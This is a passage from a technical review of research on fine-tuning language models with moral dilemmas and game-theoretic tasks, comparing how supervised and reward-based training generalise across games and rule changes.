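### Training on moral dilemmas

Later studies have used written dilemmas with many different situations, where no single action is right throughout. (Work that starts from games has continued too. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned selfish and moral agents on a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, and a later section takes up their tests outside games.)

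In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) doubt that the tests by Tennant and colleagues prove generalisation, because the training was long and the test games resembled the training game. They took 680 two-option dilemmas on which human annotators disagreed, and had Claude Sonnet 4 choose an option according to utilitarian ethics, deontological ethics and virtue ethics, which asks what kind of person an action would make you. In 171 dilemmas, the three views did not all agree. In one of these, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian choice was to kill him, and the other two were to refuse.

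An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each moral view. They used 119 of the 171 dilemmas for training and 50 for testing. A model gained 3 points for choosing the option that its view favoured and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could gain up to 2 more points for using the view's vocabulary in its reasoning, so a wrong choice scored at most 1 point and a right one at least 3. The test prompts did not mention any moral view.

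They measured success with an alignment score, which compares how often the model's choices match each of the three views and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained as utilitarian | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained as deontologist | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

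The model trained on virtue ethics never rose above its starting score. An and Du think this is because the original model already leaned toward virtue ethics.

The scores are calculated with exponentials, as in the reward formula of the previous section, so they magnify differences and can't be read as percentages of correct answers. With a temperature of 0.1, for example, the virtue score of 0.586 would correspond to a lead of only about 10 percentage points over the other two views in the underlying rates. An and Du also report the best score that each model reached on the test dilemmas during training. The deontological model reached its best score halfway through training and then declined. Choosing the best moment by the test results makes generalisation look better than it would for someone who had to stop training without seeing those results.

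An and Du's dilemmas may also let a model score well by habitually choosing one label. The first option agrees with deontology in 74.7 per cent of cases and with utilitarianism in 58.5 per cent. If those rates cover all 680 dilemmas, as seems likely, the first option must be the deontological one in at least 64 per cent of the 171 disputed cases, and the second must be the utilitarian one at least as often. A model that always chose the second option would therefore look quite utilitarian. The utilitarian model probably learned more than that, given its high score, but An and Du don't report testing it with the options in reverse order, a test that Tennant and colleagues' models failed.

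De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) ran such a test in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to check that each contained two duties that could not both be met. Gemma 4, a small Google model, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from a given ethical viewpoint. The same model compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the ones it judged better. To prevent a preference for whichever argument came first, the model judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

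The share of verdicts that changed when the two options switched places fell from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent on 680 unfamiliar dilemmas. This is a clear improvement by the standard that the game-trained models failed, but the model's judgement did not get better. Its accuracy on fables with a known moral fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. It sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44.0 per cent of cases, compared with 45.3) and accepted a user's framing of the problem more often (7.5 per cent, up from 5.2).

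Training had made the model's advice more direct, with more use of "must" and "should", and a model that commits firmly to an answer may change it less when the options are reordered. But when the model judged arguments from a separate collection, the share of verdicts that changed with the order rose from about 30 to 38.5 per cent after training. The original model could also give steadier verdicts on the dilemmas without training. With four worked examples in the prompt, it changed its verdict after reordering in only 2.1 per cent of cases, though it also accepted the user's framing far more often, in 29.0 per cent.

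## Which games prepare a model for which other games?

The experiments described so far each trained a model on one game or one fixed set of tasks, so they don't show whether a different game would have worked better. Caiata and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They trained each of 49 models separately on 15 games, producing 735 trained copies, and tested each copy on every game. None of the models had more than three billion parameters.

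The 15 games include the four described earlier. In two others, Deadlock and Compromise, a player always does better by defecting, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mutual defection is better for both players than mutual cooperation. In Pure Coordination, the two players only need to choose the same action. The rest include Rock-Paper-Scissors, a firm's decision whether to enter a market, and an inspector's decision whether to check on a worker.

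Each test used 2,000 new payoff tables with random letters for the actions, so a model couldn't do well by memorising prompts, as the student trained on twenty scenarios could.

### The transfer score

Caiata and colleagues measured a model's error as the average squared difference between its probabilities for the actions and the equilibrium probabilities. They then compared the error on a test game before and after training on a different game:

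transfer score = log((error before + 0.003) / (error after + 0.003))

Suppose an untrained model cooperates 60 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the equilibrium is never to cooperate. Its error is 0.6², or 0.36. If training on another game lowers its cooperation rate to 20 per cent, the error falls to 0.04 and the score is log(0.363/0.043), or 2.13. If the rate rises to 80 per cent instead, the score is −0.57, and if the rate stays the same, the score is 0.

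Because the score uses a logarithm, the same reduction in error counts more when the error is already small. Reducing it from 0.04 to 0.01 scores 1.20, while reducing it from 0.36 to 0.33 scores only 0.09.

### Two numbers for each game

To predict these scores, Caiata and colleagues described each game with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the entropy of equilibrium play, which measures how evenly a player at equilibrium spreads its choices. In a game with two actions, if the equilibrium is to cooperate with probability q, the entropy is

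−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The second number, best-response switching, measures how much a player's best reply depends on what the opponent does. It uses the same formula, but here q is the share of the opponent's actions to which cooperating is the best reply.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is pure defection, so the entropy is 0. Defecting is the best reply whichever action the opponent takes, so switching is also 0.

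In a Stag Hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the mixed equilibrium has q = (1 − 0)/(4 − 0 − 3 + 1) = 1/2, so the entropy is 1. Switching is also 1, because the best reply to cooperation is to cooperate and the best reply to defection is to defect. If R is 6 instead, q falls to 1/4 and the entropy to 0.81, while switching stays at 1. Caiata and colleagues averaged entropy and switching over many payoff tables to get one pair of values per game.

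### Predicting transfer to an unseen game

They fitted a regression to predict the transfer score from the numbers for the training game, the numbers for the test game, and the differences and products of the two. In the stricter of two tests, they removed one game, fitted the regression to the other fourteen, and predicted every score that involved the missing game. In the milder test, they removed only one pair of games at a time.

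Caiata and colleagues compared the predictions with those of a regression that used only the identities of the games, with one effect for each training game and one for each test game. The two numbers reduced the squared prediction error by 0.360 in the stricter test (95 per cent interval 0.180 to 0.520) and by 0.386 in the milder one. These figures are in squared units of the transfer score, not percentages. They don't give the total error, so it is unclear how accurate the predictions were.

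Game identity is a weak baseline in the stricter test, because it contains no information about games left out of the data used to fit the regression. It also can't represent a training game that helps with one test game but not another, because it only adds an effect for the training game to an effect for the test game. Effects specific to a pairing account for 63.5 per cent of the variation between pairs, although the interval is wide (18.3 to 72.5 per cent).

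The regression also penalises large effects, which probably puts game identity at a further disadvantage because each training game's effect is estimated from only a fourteenth of the data. By a rough calculation, the penalty would shrink such an effect to about 40 per cent of its size, compared with about 90 per cent for an effect estimated from all the data. Caiata and colleagues also chose the penalty's strength by performance in the stricter test, so that test is less independent.

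The comparison with other descriptions of the games is more informative, because those descriptions cover the missing game. The raw payoffs predicted no better than game identity, and a summary that splits the payoffs into potential and cyclical parts did worse, by 0.132. A description based on which changes of action would benefit a player did well when a single pair was missing (0.309) but had no reliable advantage when a whole game was missing. Only the two numbers, together or separately, predicted reliably better than game identity in both tests.

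The pair of games accounted for 77.1 per cent of the variation in transfer scores and the choice of model for only 2.8 per cent. Most of the rest came from models responding differently to particular pairs. The model might matter more with lighter training, because training that changed every parameter may have erased much of the difference between these small models.

### Helpful pairs and the Harmony exception

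Chicken, the market entry game and Pure Coordination were the best training games on average. Harmony, the Trust Game and a pricing game called Bertrand Duopoly were the worst. The Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock and Compromise helped one another more than almost any other games did.

Harmony has the same two numbers as those three games, 0 and 0, but training did not transfer meaningfully between Harmony and the other three in either direction. Caiata and colleagues attribute this to the equilibrium action, which is cooperative in Harmony and self-interested in the other three.

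That can't be the whole explanation. Cooperating in Harmony is also in a player's own interest, and the random letters don't tell the model which action is the cooperative one. It has to choose an action from the payoffs. Here are four rules it could have learned, and whether each picks the equilibrium action:

| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Deadlock | Compromise | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose what pays more whatever the other player does | right | right | right | right |
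| Choose the action with the highest possible payoff | right | right | right | right |
| Choose the action with the better worst case | right | right | right | right |
| Choose what pays more when the players choose differently | right | right | right | wrong |

A model that had learned any of the first three rules would have played Harmony well too. The last rule fits the results better. When the players choose differently, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, and T is larger in all four games. But a model that consistently followed this rule would always defect in Harmony, so training should have made its play there clearly worse, rather than just failing to improve it. The trained models may have combined several cues, but they don't seem to have learned the general principle of choosing an action that always gives the higher payoff.

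### Strategy or just spreading answers?

In nine of the 15 games, the target is a mixed equilibrium. A model could improve on many of these by spreading its answers more evenly, without learning anything about strategy.

Pure Coordination was one of the three best training games, even though it can't teach a model how payoffs should affect its choice. Its target is to choose each action half the time, whatever the payoffs, so the training answers are random letters. A model can still learn from them to spread its probabilities evenly.

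To see how far this could go, imagine an untrained model that always gives the first letter in the prompt a probability of 90 per cent. Now compare two trained versions. One gives both actions 50 per cent in every game. The other gives one action 95 per cent, and picks the right one in the Prisoner's Dilemma but a random one in the other two games. Their transfer scores would be:

| Test game | Equilibrium probability of cooperating | Spreads evenly | Commits to one action |
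|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0.49 | 4.32 |
| Stag Hunt, stag worth 6 | 1/4 | 1.24 | −0.17 |
| Pure Coordination (either action) | 1/2 | 4.00 | −0.23 |

Spreading probability evenly across actions improves all three scores. It helps even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because squared error heavily penalizes a confident wrong answer. Committing to one action helps only when the model picks the right one. This matches the published averages, since the three best training games have mixed targets and the three worst have pure ones.

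The two predictors also largely capture this distinction. By definition, switching is exactly 1 in all nine games with a mixed target, and both predictors are 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Harmony, Deadlock and Compromise. Only the Trust Game and Bertrand Duopoly combine a pure target with a best reply that changes. The predictors may therefore mostly separate games that call for spreading answers from games that call for committing to one.

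Spreading can't explain the strong transfer among the Prisoner's Dilemma, Deadlock and Compromise. When actions are labeled with random letters, a model can commit to the right one only by using the payoffs, so training must have taught it to make at least some use of them.

Comparing answers across payoff tables within the same game would show how much the models learn beyond spreading their answers. When the stag's value rises from 4 to 6, a model that has learned the mixed equilibrium should cut its cooperation rate from 1/2 to 1/4, while one that only spreads its answers would stay at 1/2. Caiata and colleagues report average errors, which don't distinguish between these two behaviors. Their Pure Coordination scores could also serve as a baseline. If the models learn more than to spread their answers, they should score better than this baseline in any other game with a mixed target.

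Which games appear to help each other also depends on which equilibrium is used as the target. Six of the nine games with a mixed target also have pure equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a model that always hunts the stag has an error of 0.25 under the mixed target of 1/2. If the target were instead for both players to hunt the stag, the game's entropy would be 0 and the same model would have no error.

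The models were also very small by current standards and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. A larger model that works through the payoffs might transfer better between games that share a principle. Each test was a single round with two players and two or three actions, so a model could not respond to an opponent's earlier moves. Caiata and colleagues leave larger and repeated games to future work, though Nie and colleagues tested transfer to larger matrices.

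### Training on several games at once

A trainer doesn't have to pick one game. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, used rewards to train two Qwen2.5 models on nine matrix games, on tic-tac-toe, and on Who's the Spy. In the last of these, four players describe a secret word and try to identify the one player whose word is different. The table gives success rates in per cent for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, then for the one with 7 billion:

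| Training | Matrix games | Tic-tac-toe | Who's the Spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 / 40 | 1 / 40 | 2 / 25 |
| Matrix games | 44 / 64 | 34 / 23 | 14 / 27 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 32 / 57 | 75 / 78 | 21 / 33 |
| Who's the Spy | 21 / 43 | 0 / 38 | 33 / 37 |
| All three and maths, mixed | 44 / 52 | 28 / 27 | 17 / 34 |
| All three and maths, in turn | 55 / 49 | 80 / 36 | 41 / 42 |

Transfer between two games can depend on which one the model was trained on. Training on tic-tac-toe raised the larger model's success in matrix games from 40 to 57 per cent, but training on matrix games lowered its success in tic-tac-toe from 40 to 23 per cent. Each rate comes from 100 rounds and has a standard error of up to 5 points, so both changes are probably not due to chance.

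The smaller model's gains are harder to interpret because it started near zero. Even training on mathematics alone tripled its success in matrix games, from 7 to 21 per cent. Some of the gains may come from learning to give a valid answer.

Mixed training combines examples from all the tasks in each update. Lyu and colleagues think this makes the training signal less clear, because rewards and answer lengths differ so much between tasks. Their alternative updates the model on one task at a time and cycles through them. With this method, the smaller model did better in every game than a copy trained on that game alone. The larger model did not, and its success rate in tic-tac-toe was 36 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the copy trained only on that game and 40 per cent before this training.

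The matrix-game training may also be flawed. To vary the numbers, Lyu and colleagues multiplied some payoff tables by −1. This reverses every comparison between payoffs, so it doesn't preserve the equilibria, although they state that it does. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. After multiplication, cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting whether the other player cooperates (−3 instead of −5) or defects (0 instead of −1). If they kept the original equilibrium as the correct answer, training on the altered tables rewarded the wrong action.

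They also report that training on all the tasks in turn gave the larger model an average of 57.4 on four general tests, compared with 42.0 after training on mathematics alone. But the four scores they list for mathematics training average 52.5, so the gain is about 5 points, not 15.

Transfer between card games can also depend on its direction. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?*, trained models on eight card games separately and tested each model on all eight. Two of the games, GuanDan and DouDizhu, have similar rules. Training on GuanDan raised a Llama model's win rate in DouDizhu from 16 to 46 per cent, but after training on DouDizhu it still won no rounds of GuanDan. Training on one of three poker variants more consistently improved play in the others, and Wang and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on how similar the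 rules are.

A model may fall back on a habit when a new game isn't similar to the one it was trained on. Five Qwen models, each trained on a different game (DouDizhu, GuanDan, mahjong, Uno or gin rummy), all scored exactly 0.637 in Leduc Hold'em, a simple form of poker. Identical scores would be unlikely unless the models were playing in almost the same way.

When Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen model on all eight games together, it improved in DouDizhu but got worse in several others. They attribute the declines to conflict between the games. But the combined set had fewer examples of each game (50,000 for gin rummy, for example, instead of 400,000), so conflict may not be the only cause.

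Other studies have trained models on several games and tested them on new ones. In *Orak*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models on stronger models' play in ten video games, then tested them on two others. In Super Mario, the three-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.8 to 34.4 out of 100, a gain smaller than the spread between attempts. In the number puzzle 2048, its score rose from 0.1 to 3.1, while human novices averaged 22.7. Park and colleagues suggest that the puzzle gain came partly from a training game with a similar grid and the same four moves. They attribute much of the improvement in new stages of the training games to the models choosing valid actions more reliably.

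*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through self-play, in which one model plays every role and learns from the results. It used tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, then tested the model on a harder relative of each. The model trained on all three improved by 28.7 per cent in the harder poker game and 22.9 per cent in the harder Hanabi. Training on tic-tac-toe alone also improved play in the small version of Hanabi, so some of the skill carried over between games with different rules. But the training also penalised invalid moves heavily, so these gains, too, may partly come from giving valid answers more reliably.

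Training on more games doesn't always help much more than training on one. In *SPIRAL*, another self-play study, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that training on one poker game raised a model's average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 43.4, while training on three games raised it to 44.5.

### Better play is not a social disposition

These studies measure how well models play, not whether they are inclined to cooperate. Caiata and colleagues count more defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as successful transfer, which a trainer who wanted a cooperative model would consider a failure.

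More defection doesn't show that selfishness has transferred, either. In a Deadlock game with T = 3, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, mutual defection gives each player 2 points and mutual cooperation only 1, so a generous player would defect too. If training on this game makes a model defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the model may have learned to put its own points first, or it may have learned only a way of picking an action from the payoffs.

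The self-play games are no better for testing whether a model is disposed to cooperate. Hanabi players share every point, so a player never has to sacrifice points to help a partner. In poker and tic-tac-toe, one player's gain is the other's loss. A model could improve at all of these games and still defect in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

Caiata and colleagues' design could measure whether a disposition transfers if models were trained toward a different target, such as the highest combined payoff for the two players. That target requires cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defecting in the Deadlock game above. A model trained on one game and tested on the other would have to change its action to keep pursuing the same value, so a habit of cooperating or defecting would not be enough.

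## Does it matter whether the model learns from examples or from rewards?

Some of the studies in the previous section trained models on example answers, and others used rewards. They also differed in their games, models and amounts of data, so their results can't show whether the method matters. A few groups have compared the two methods directly, mostly on puzzles and mathematics. The best-known comparison led to the slogan that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement fine-tuning generalises. Later experiments suggest that much of the gap between the methods came from the training data.

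### New card values and new directions

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on two tasks, then changed a rule in each task for the test.

In the card game, the model gets four cards and must write a formula that uses each number once and equals 24. The prompt gives the values of the face cards. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Suppose the cards are a king, a 4 and two 2s. Under the training rule, (10 + 2) × (4 − 2) equals 24. Under the test rule, the king is worth 13, so the model needs a different formula, such as 2 × 13 − 4 ÷ 2.

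In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. During training it turned by naming a compass direction, such as "north", but in the test it had to name a direction relative to the way it was facing, such as "left".

Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some supervised training, and used the same amount of computing. The table gives results under the changed rules, as the percentage of card problems solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly:

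| Task | Before | After training on examples | After training on rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Supervised training clearly hurt performance, especially in navigation, where the model probably kept naming compass directions. It is less certain that rewards helped in the card game. The gain was 3.5 points, which is only about one standard error if Chu and colleagues used 234 test problems, as a later replication did.

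Rewards also did better when only the appearance of the task changed. After training on black suits, the model's success with red suits rose from 23.6 to 41.2 per cent with rewards and fell to 13.7 per cent with examples. However, with card images, training on examples also did worse than rewards under the rule used in training, even after ten further attempts with other settings. Some of the gap with images therefore reflects failure to learn the original task rather than poor generalisation.

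Reward training on the text card game failed in every run that skipped supervised training, because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't score. Chu and colleagues also let the model revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. For the same amount of computing, reward training improved success under the new card values by 0.48 points with one round of checking and by 5.99 points with ten.

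### A rule that never changed in training

The sentence about face cards was the same in every training prompt, so a model could ignore it and still get every training problem right. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with the card game and with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

Lin and colleagues trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then gave them prompts that renamed the moves, for example with 1 for up and 2 for down. A Qwen model that solved 98 per cent of the ordinary puzzles solved none of the renamed ones. They then kept the renamed prompts but had the program accept only the original words. The model solved 93 per cent, so it could still play but was ignoring the part of the prompt that named the moves, which had never varied in training.

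To fix this, they drew four random words for the moves in each training example. They also tried examples that included worked reasoning. Here are the Qwen model's success rates in per cent. The harder puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes instead of one:

| Training | Original names | Numbers as names | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed names | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| Answers only, varied names | 91 | 89 | 9 |
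| Reasoning, fixed names | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| Reasoning, varied names | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| Rewards | 90 | 69 | 10 |

Varying the names fixed the failure with new names but didn't help with harder puzzles, which required reasoning in the examples.

On the face-card test that Chu and colleagues used, the Qwen model trained on examples with varied card values but no reasoning solved only 7 per cent of problems in which the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13. When the examples also included reasoning, it solved 89 per cent, compared with 80 per cent after reward training. Fixed prompts are therefore only part of the explanation. The varied training rules never made a card worth more than 10, so this test also required unfamiliar arithmetic.

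These results don't show that rewards are unnecessary, because rewards helped to produce the examples the students learned from. Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from another Qwen model that they had first trained on each task with rewards, and they kept only its correct answers. The reward-trained models were also a weak comparison in Sokoban, where the Llama version solved only 43 per cent of ordinary puzzles.

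### When to stop training

The length of supervised training also matters. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game experiment in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, testing the models at many points during supervised training. The Llama model's results with the new card values peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and then declined, while its results under the training rule kept improving. Training with rewards recovered some of the loss but rarely took the model above its earlier peak. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes a similar decline after a peak about a fifth of the way through training.

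The effect of reward training depended on when it began. In a series of runs with a Qwen model, starting it from checkpoint 800 raised success with the new card values from 14.1 to 19.7 per cent. Starting it from checkpoint 1,300 lowered success from 18.0 to 8.6 per cent. Jin and colleagues think that rewards work best when the model produces a fair mix of right and wrong answers, because otherwise comparing its answers teaches it little.

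The peak is probably somewhat exaggerated, since it is the highest of many noisy measurements, each with a standard error of 2 or 3 points. Jin and colleagues also trained a Qwen model on general mathematical reasoning. Its average on other tests fell from 55.3 to 51.1 after supervised training, then recovered to 54.6 after training with rewards. But 55.3 seems to be the model's score before either kind of training, so supervised training produced no early improvement in that experiment.

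Training for longer sometimes helps a model generalise, though. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the problems, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had improved little on some tests outside mathematics and had got worse on others. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent on coding.

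Repetition seems to have helped. With the same number of training steps, the model scored 59.9 per cent on the science questions after eight passes over 2,500 examples, compared with 46.8 per cent after one pass over 20,000. Broad declines appeared mainly when Ren and colleagues made the training much more aggressive. Weaker models benefited less and tended to just write longer answers.

The two results are compatible because the examples were very different. A short answer under one fixed rule is easy to learn, and further training can turn it into a habit. Long reasoning about varied problems takes longer to learn, so training on it can look useless if the model is tested early.

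### Equal amounts of data

Reward training usually gives a model more answers to learn from. In the mathematics experiments from *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reward training used eight answers to each question, while the supervised training it is usually compared with uses one.

Reward training raised a Qwen2.5 model's average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct answer per question did worse. Supervised training on 39,000 correct answers, as many as the reward run had produced, nearly matched reward training. It did match it when Hou and colleagues added 98,000 incorrect answers, which may still contain useful steps. Supervised training on a mixture of answers, 90 per cent from a reward-trained copy of the same model and 10 per cent from a larger model, did better than reward training.

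Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to rare solution methods, which appear more often in larger sets of answers. But most answers in the best mixture again came from a model trained on rewards, so this experiment also compares ways to pass on solutions that rewards had helped to find.

Some of the gap may also come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the untrained model scored 9.2 per cent, the reward-trained model 45.7, and a model trained on the larger model's answers 1.1. Random guessing would score about 10 per cent, so the 1.1 more likely means that the marking program couldn't find the model's choices than that the model had lost its knowledge.

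Other studies disagree about how much the method matters. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), models trained on questions about what one person believes answered such questions about equally well whether they learned from rewards (95 per cent) or examples (93 per cent). On questions about what one person thinks another believes, the reward-trained models did better, scoring 74 per cent against 65. But in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), reward training made agents worse in unfamiliar domains, though less so in domains that earlier supervised training had covered. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close the gap between supervised and reward training, for models that process images, by filtering the supervised data.

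### Famous games and anonymous matrices

Nie and colleagues offer the most direct comparison in games, because they gave both methods a new payoff matrix at every training step, so neither could succeed by memorising answers. All the games were zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss.

They report that their untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, did well on named games, but they don't list results for each one. The model failed on most anonymous games. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered its success on the smallest anonymous games from 34 to 10 per cent, which they interpret as a sign that it was matching templates instead of calculating.

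Nie and colleagues then trained one set of models on exact equilibria from a solver, a program that computes them. They trained another set on rewards that measured how close an answer was to equilibrium. Training covered only games with two or three actions per player. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the best of four answers first and the first answer second. The cautious rule has each player choose the action with the best worst case:

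| Actions per player | Untrained, best of four | Cautious rule | Solver examples | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 72 | 100 / 100 | 85 / 77 |
| 3 | 18 | 74 | 97 / 84 | 66 / 50 |
| 5 | 2 | 28 | 61 / 33 | 37 / 21 |
| 7 | 0 | 10 | 32 / 12 | 18 / 7 |

The cautious rule solves 72 per cent of the smallest games without randomising. The untrained model therefore failed many games in which a single action for each player would have been good enough.

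Both kinds of training carried over to larger games, but solver examples worked better at every size. The cautious rule gives only one answer, so the fairest comparison is with the models' first answers. The reward-trained models' first answers were worse than the rule's on three-action games, which they had trained on, and on five-action games.

The reward-trained models also varied much more between training runs. On games with five actions, three runs reached 58, 40 and 14 per cent. Someone who did only the first run would have concluded that rewards were almost as good as examples.

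### What the reward measured

The reward is based on exploitability, the total amount that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other stayed put. It is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In this example, the numbers are what the row player wins and the column player loses:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a model answers that both players should choose each action half the time. The row player then wins an average of 0.5 from the column player. The row player could raise that to 1 by always choosing Top, and the column player could lower it to 0 by always choosing Right. Each could therefore gain 0.5 if the other player doesn't change strategy, so the exploitability is 1. At the equilibrium, the row player chooses Top a third of the time, the column player chooses Left a third of the time, and neither can gain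 by switching.

If A is the payoff matrix and p and q are the two players' probabilities, then

exploitability = maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (pᵀA)ⱼ

The first term is the most the row player could win against q, and the second is the least the column player could lose against p. Nie and colleagues divide the exploitability by twice the range of the payoffs to get the scaled exploitability, then subtract that from 1 to get the reward. Here the exploitability is 1 and the range is 4, so the scaled exploitability is 0.125 and the reward is 0.875. They count a scaled exploitability below 0.10 as a success, so this answer narrowly fails. If both players chose their first action 40 per cent of the time, the scaled exploitability would be 0.05 and the answer would pass.

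A small change in the payoffs can completely change a solver's answer. Consider this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.01 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2 |

The column player always chooses Left, so the row player should always choose Top. If 0.01 becomes −0.01, the row player should always choose Bottom. Solver examples would therefore give a model opposite answers for two nearly identical games. But a model trained on rewards would lose very little reward if it still answered Top after the change, because its exploitability would be only 0.01 before scaling.

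Nie and colleagues prove in general that if no payoff changes by more than d, the exploitability of a fixed answer changes by at most 2d. This is because each term in the formula is the largest or smallest of several weighted averages of payoffs, and none of those averages can change by more than d.

This describes the reward but doesn't show what a model learns from it. Nie and colleagues tested whether reward-trained models coped better than example-trained ones when payoffs were drawn from a bell curve instead of the whole numbers used in training. In one run, the reward-trained model solved 83 per cent of games with eight actions per player, compared with 50 per cent for the example-trained model. The predicted advantage disappeared over three runs of each method with more games, where reward-trained models averaged 36 per cent and example-trained models 49 per cent.

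### What the padding experiment rules out

Both methods failed almost completely on random games with twelve actions per player. To find out why, Nie and colleagues added irrelevant text to three-action games to make the prompts as long as those for twelve actions. The success rate was still 83 per cent, so prompt length was not the cause.

They also turned three-action games into twelve-action games by adding useless actions, which left the equilibrium unchanged. The added rows paid the row player less than anything in the original game, and the added columns cost the column player more. As a control, they placed the same three-action games in the corner of larger random matrices. These are the success rates in per cent from one run of each method:

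| Twelve-action game | Solver examples | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 2 | 4 |
| Three-action game with useless actions | 100 | 90 |
| Three-action game inside a random one | 6 | 2 |

The models could therefore write an answer with twelve probabilities per player, and they didn't succeed merely by recognising a small game in the corner. But the useless actions are easy to spot because their payoffs are so extreme, and the correct answer gives them all a probability of zero. A random game may require many different non-zero probabilities, which are harder to work out and write down.

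Training on games with three to five actions raised success on seven-action games from 32 to 62 per cent, but the models gave no readable answers to twelve-action games. When Nie and colleagues instead trained models on games with two to five actions and had them write out their working, 93 per cent of the answers to twelve-action games were readable, but the models solved only 4 per cent of the games because their strategy was poor.

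In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple linear models to estimate the equilibrium of random zero-sum games from the internal activity of larger language models. These estimates were closer to the true equilibrium than the language models' written answers. The same kind of estimator did little better than chance when given only the payoffs, so the language models had already done some of the calculation, even though their written answers were wrong.

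### What the method itself changes

Models learn to ignore a rule that never changes in training mainly because the data lacks variety, and training with rewards doesn't prevent this. Tennant and colleagues trained their moral and selfish models with rewards, yet the models kept choosing the same label when its payoffs changed. Caiata and colleagues used examples with random letters, and their models had to use the payoffs in at least some games. The results of these two studies are the opposite of what the slogan implies.

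The training method affects which answers count as mistakes when several are correct. Jin and colleagues point out that supervised training favours the formula in the example over other correct ones, while training with a reward can give credit for all of them. In a Stag Hunt, a solver's example would train the model towards one equilibrium, but a reward based on exploitability would be equally high whether both players hunted the stag or both hunted the hare.

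That reward would also favour mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so whether a model learns to cooperate depends on what its trainers reward or put in the examples.

Two differences seem to come from the method. Reward training needs a model that already gives some valid, successful answers, while examples can teach the format and the right answer directly. Results from reward training also varied much more between runs in the matrix games. However, someone has to supply the examples, and in the strongest results for supervised training, many of them came from models trained on rewards.

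Replacing the teacher's examples with rewards would probably not have been enough in Lore and colleagues' study, because a model trained on the same twenty scenarios could have learned a rewarded action for each prompt without using the payoffs.

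## Does trained behaviour survive a new story or new partners?

A new story can change how a model plays even if nobody has trained it on games. If a trained model cooperates less in a new story, the original model might also cooperate less there, and the training may have carried over well. Measuring what the training added therefore requires comparing the trained model with the original in the same story.

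### How much a story changes an untrained model

Lorè and Heydari raised this question for language models in a paper first posted in 2023, which compared four games in five stories. The models they tested are old now, but later work supports one of their findings, that how much models cooperate depends on the players' relationship to each other.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine newer models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a repeated public goods game. Each game had a neutral version and three versions in which cooperating was the ethical choice. In one, two business partners have signed a contract to report and pool their earnings truthfully. In another, two rival AI companies choose whether to respect or violate their users' privacy. In the third, competing manufacturers choose between a cheap household cleaner that harms the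 environment and a safe one.

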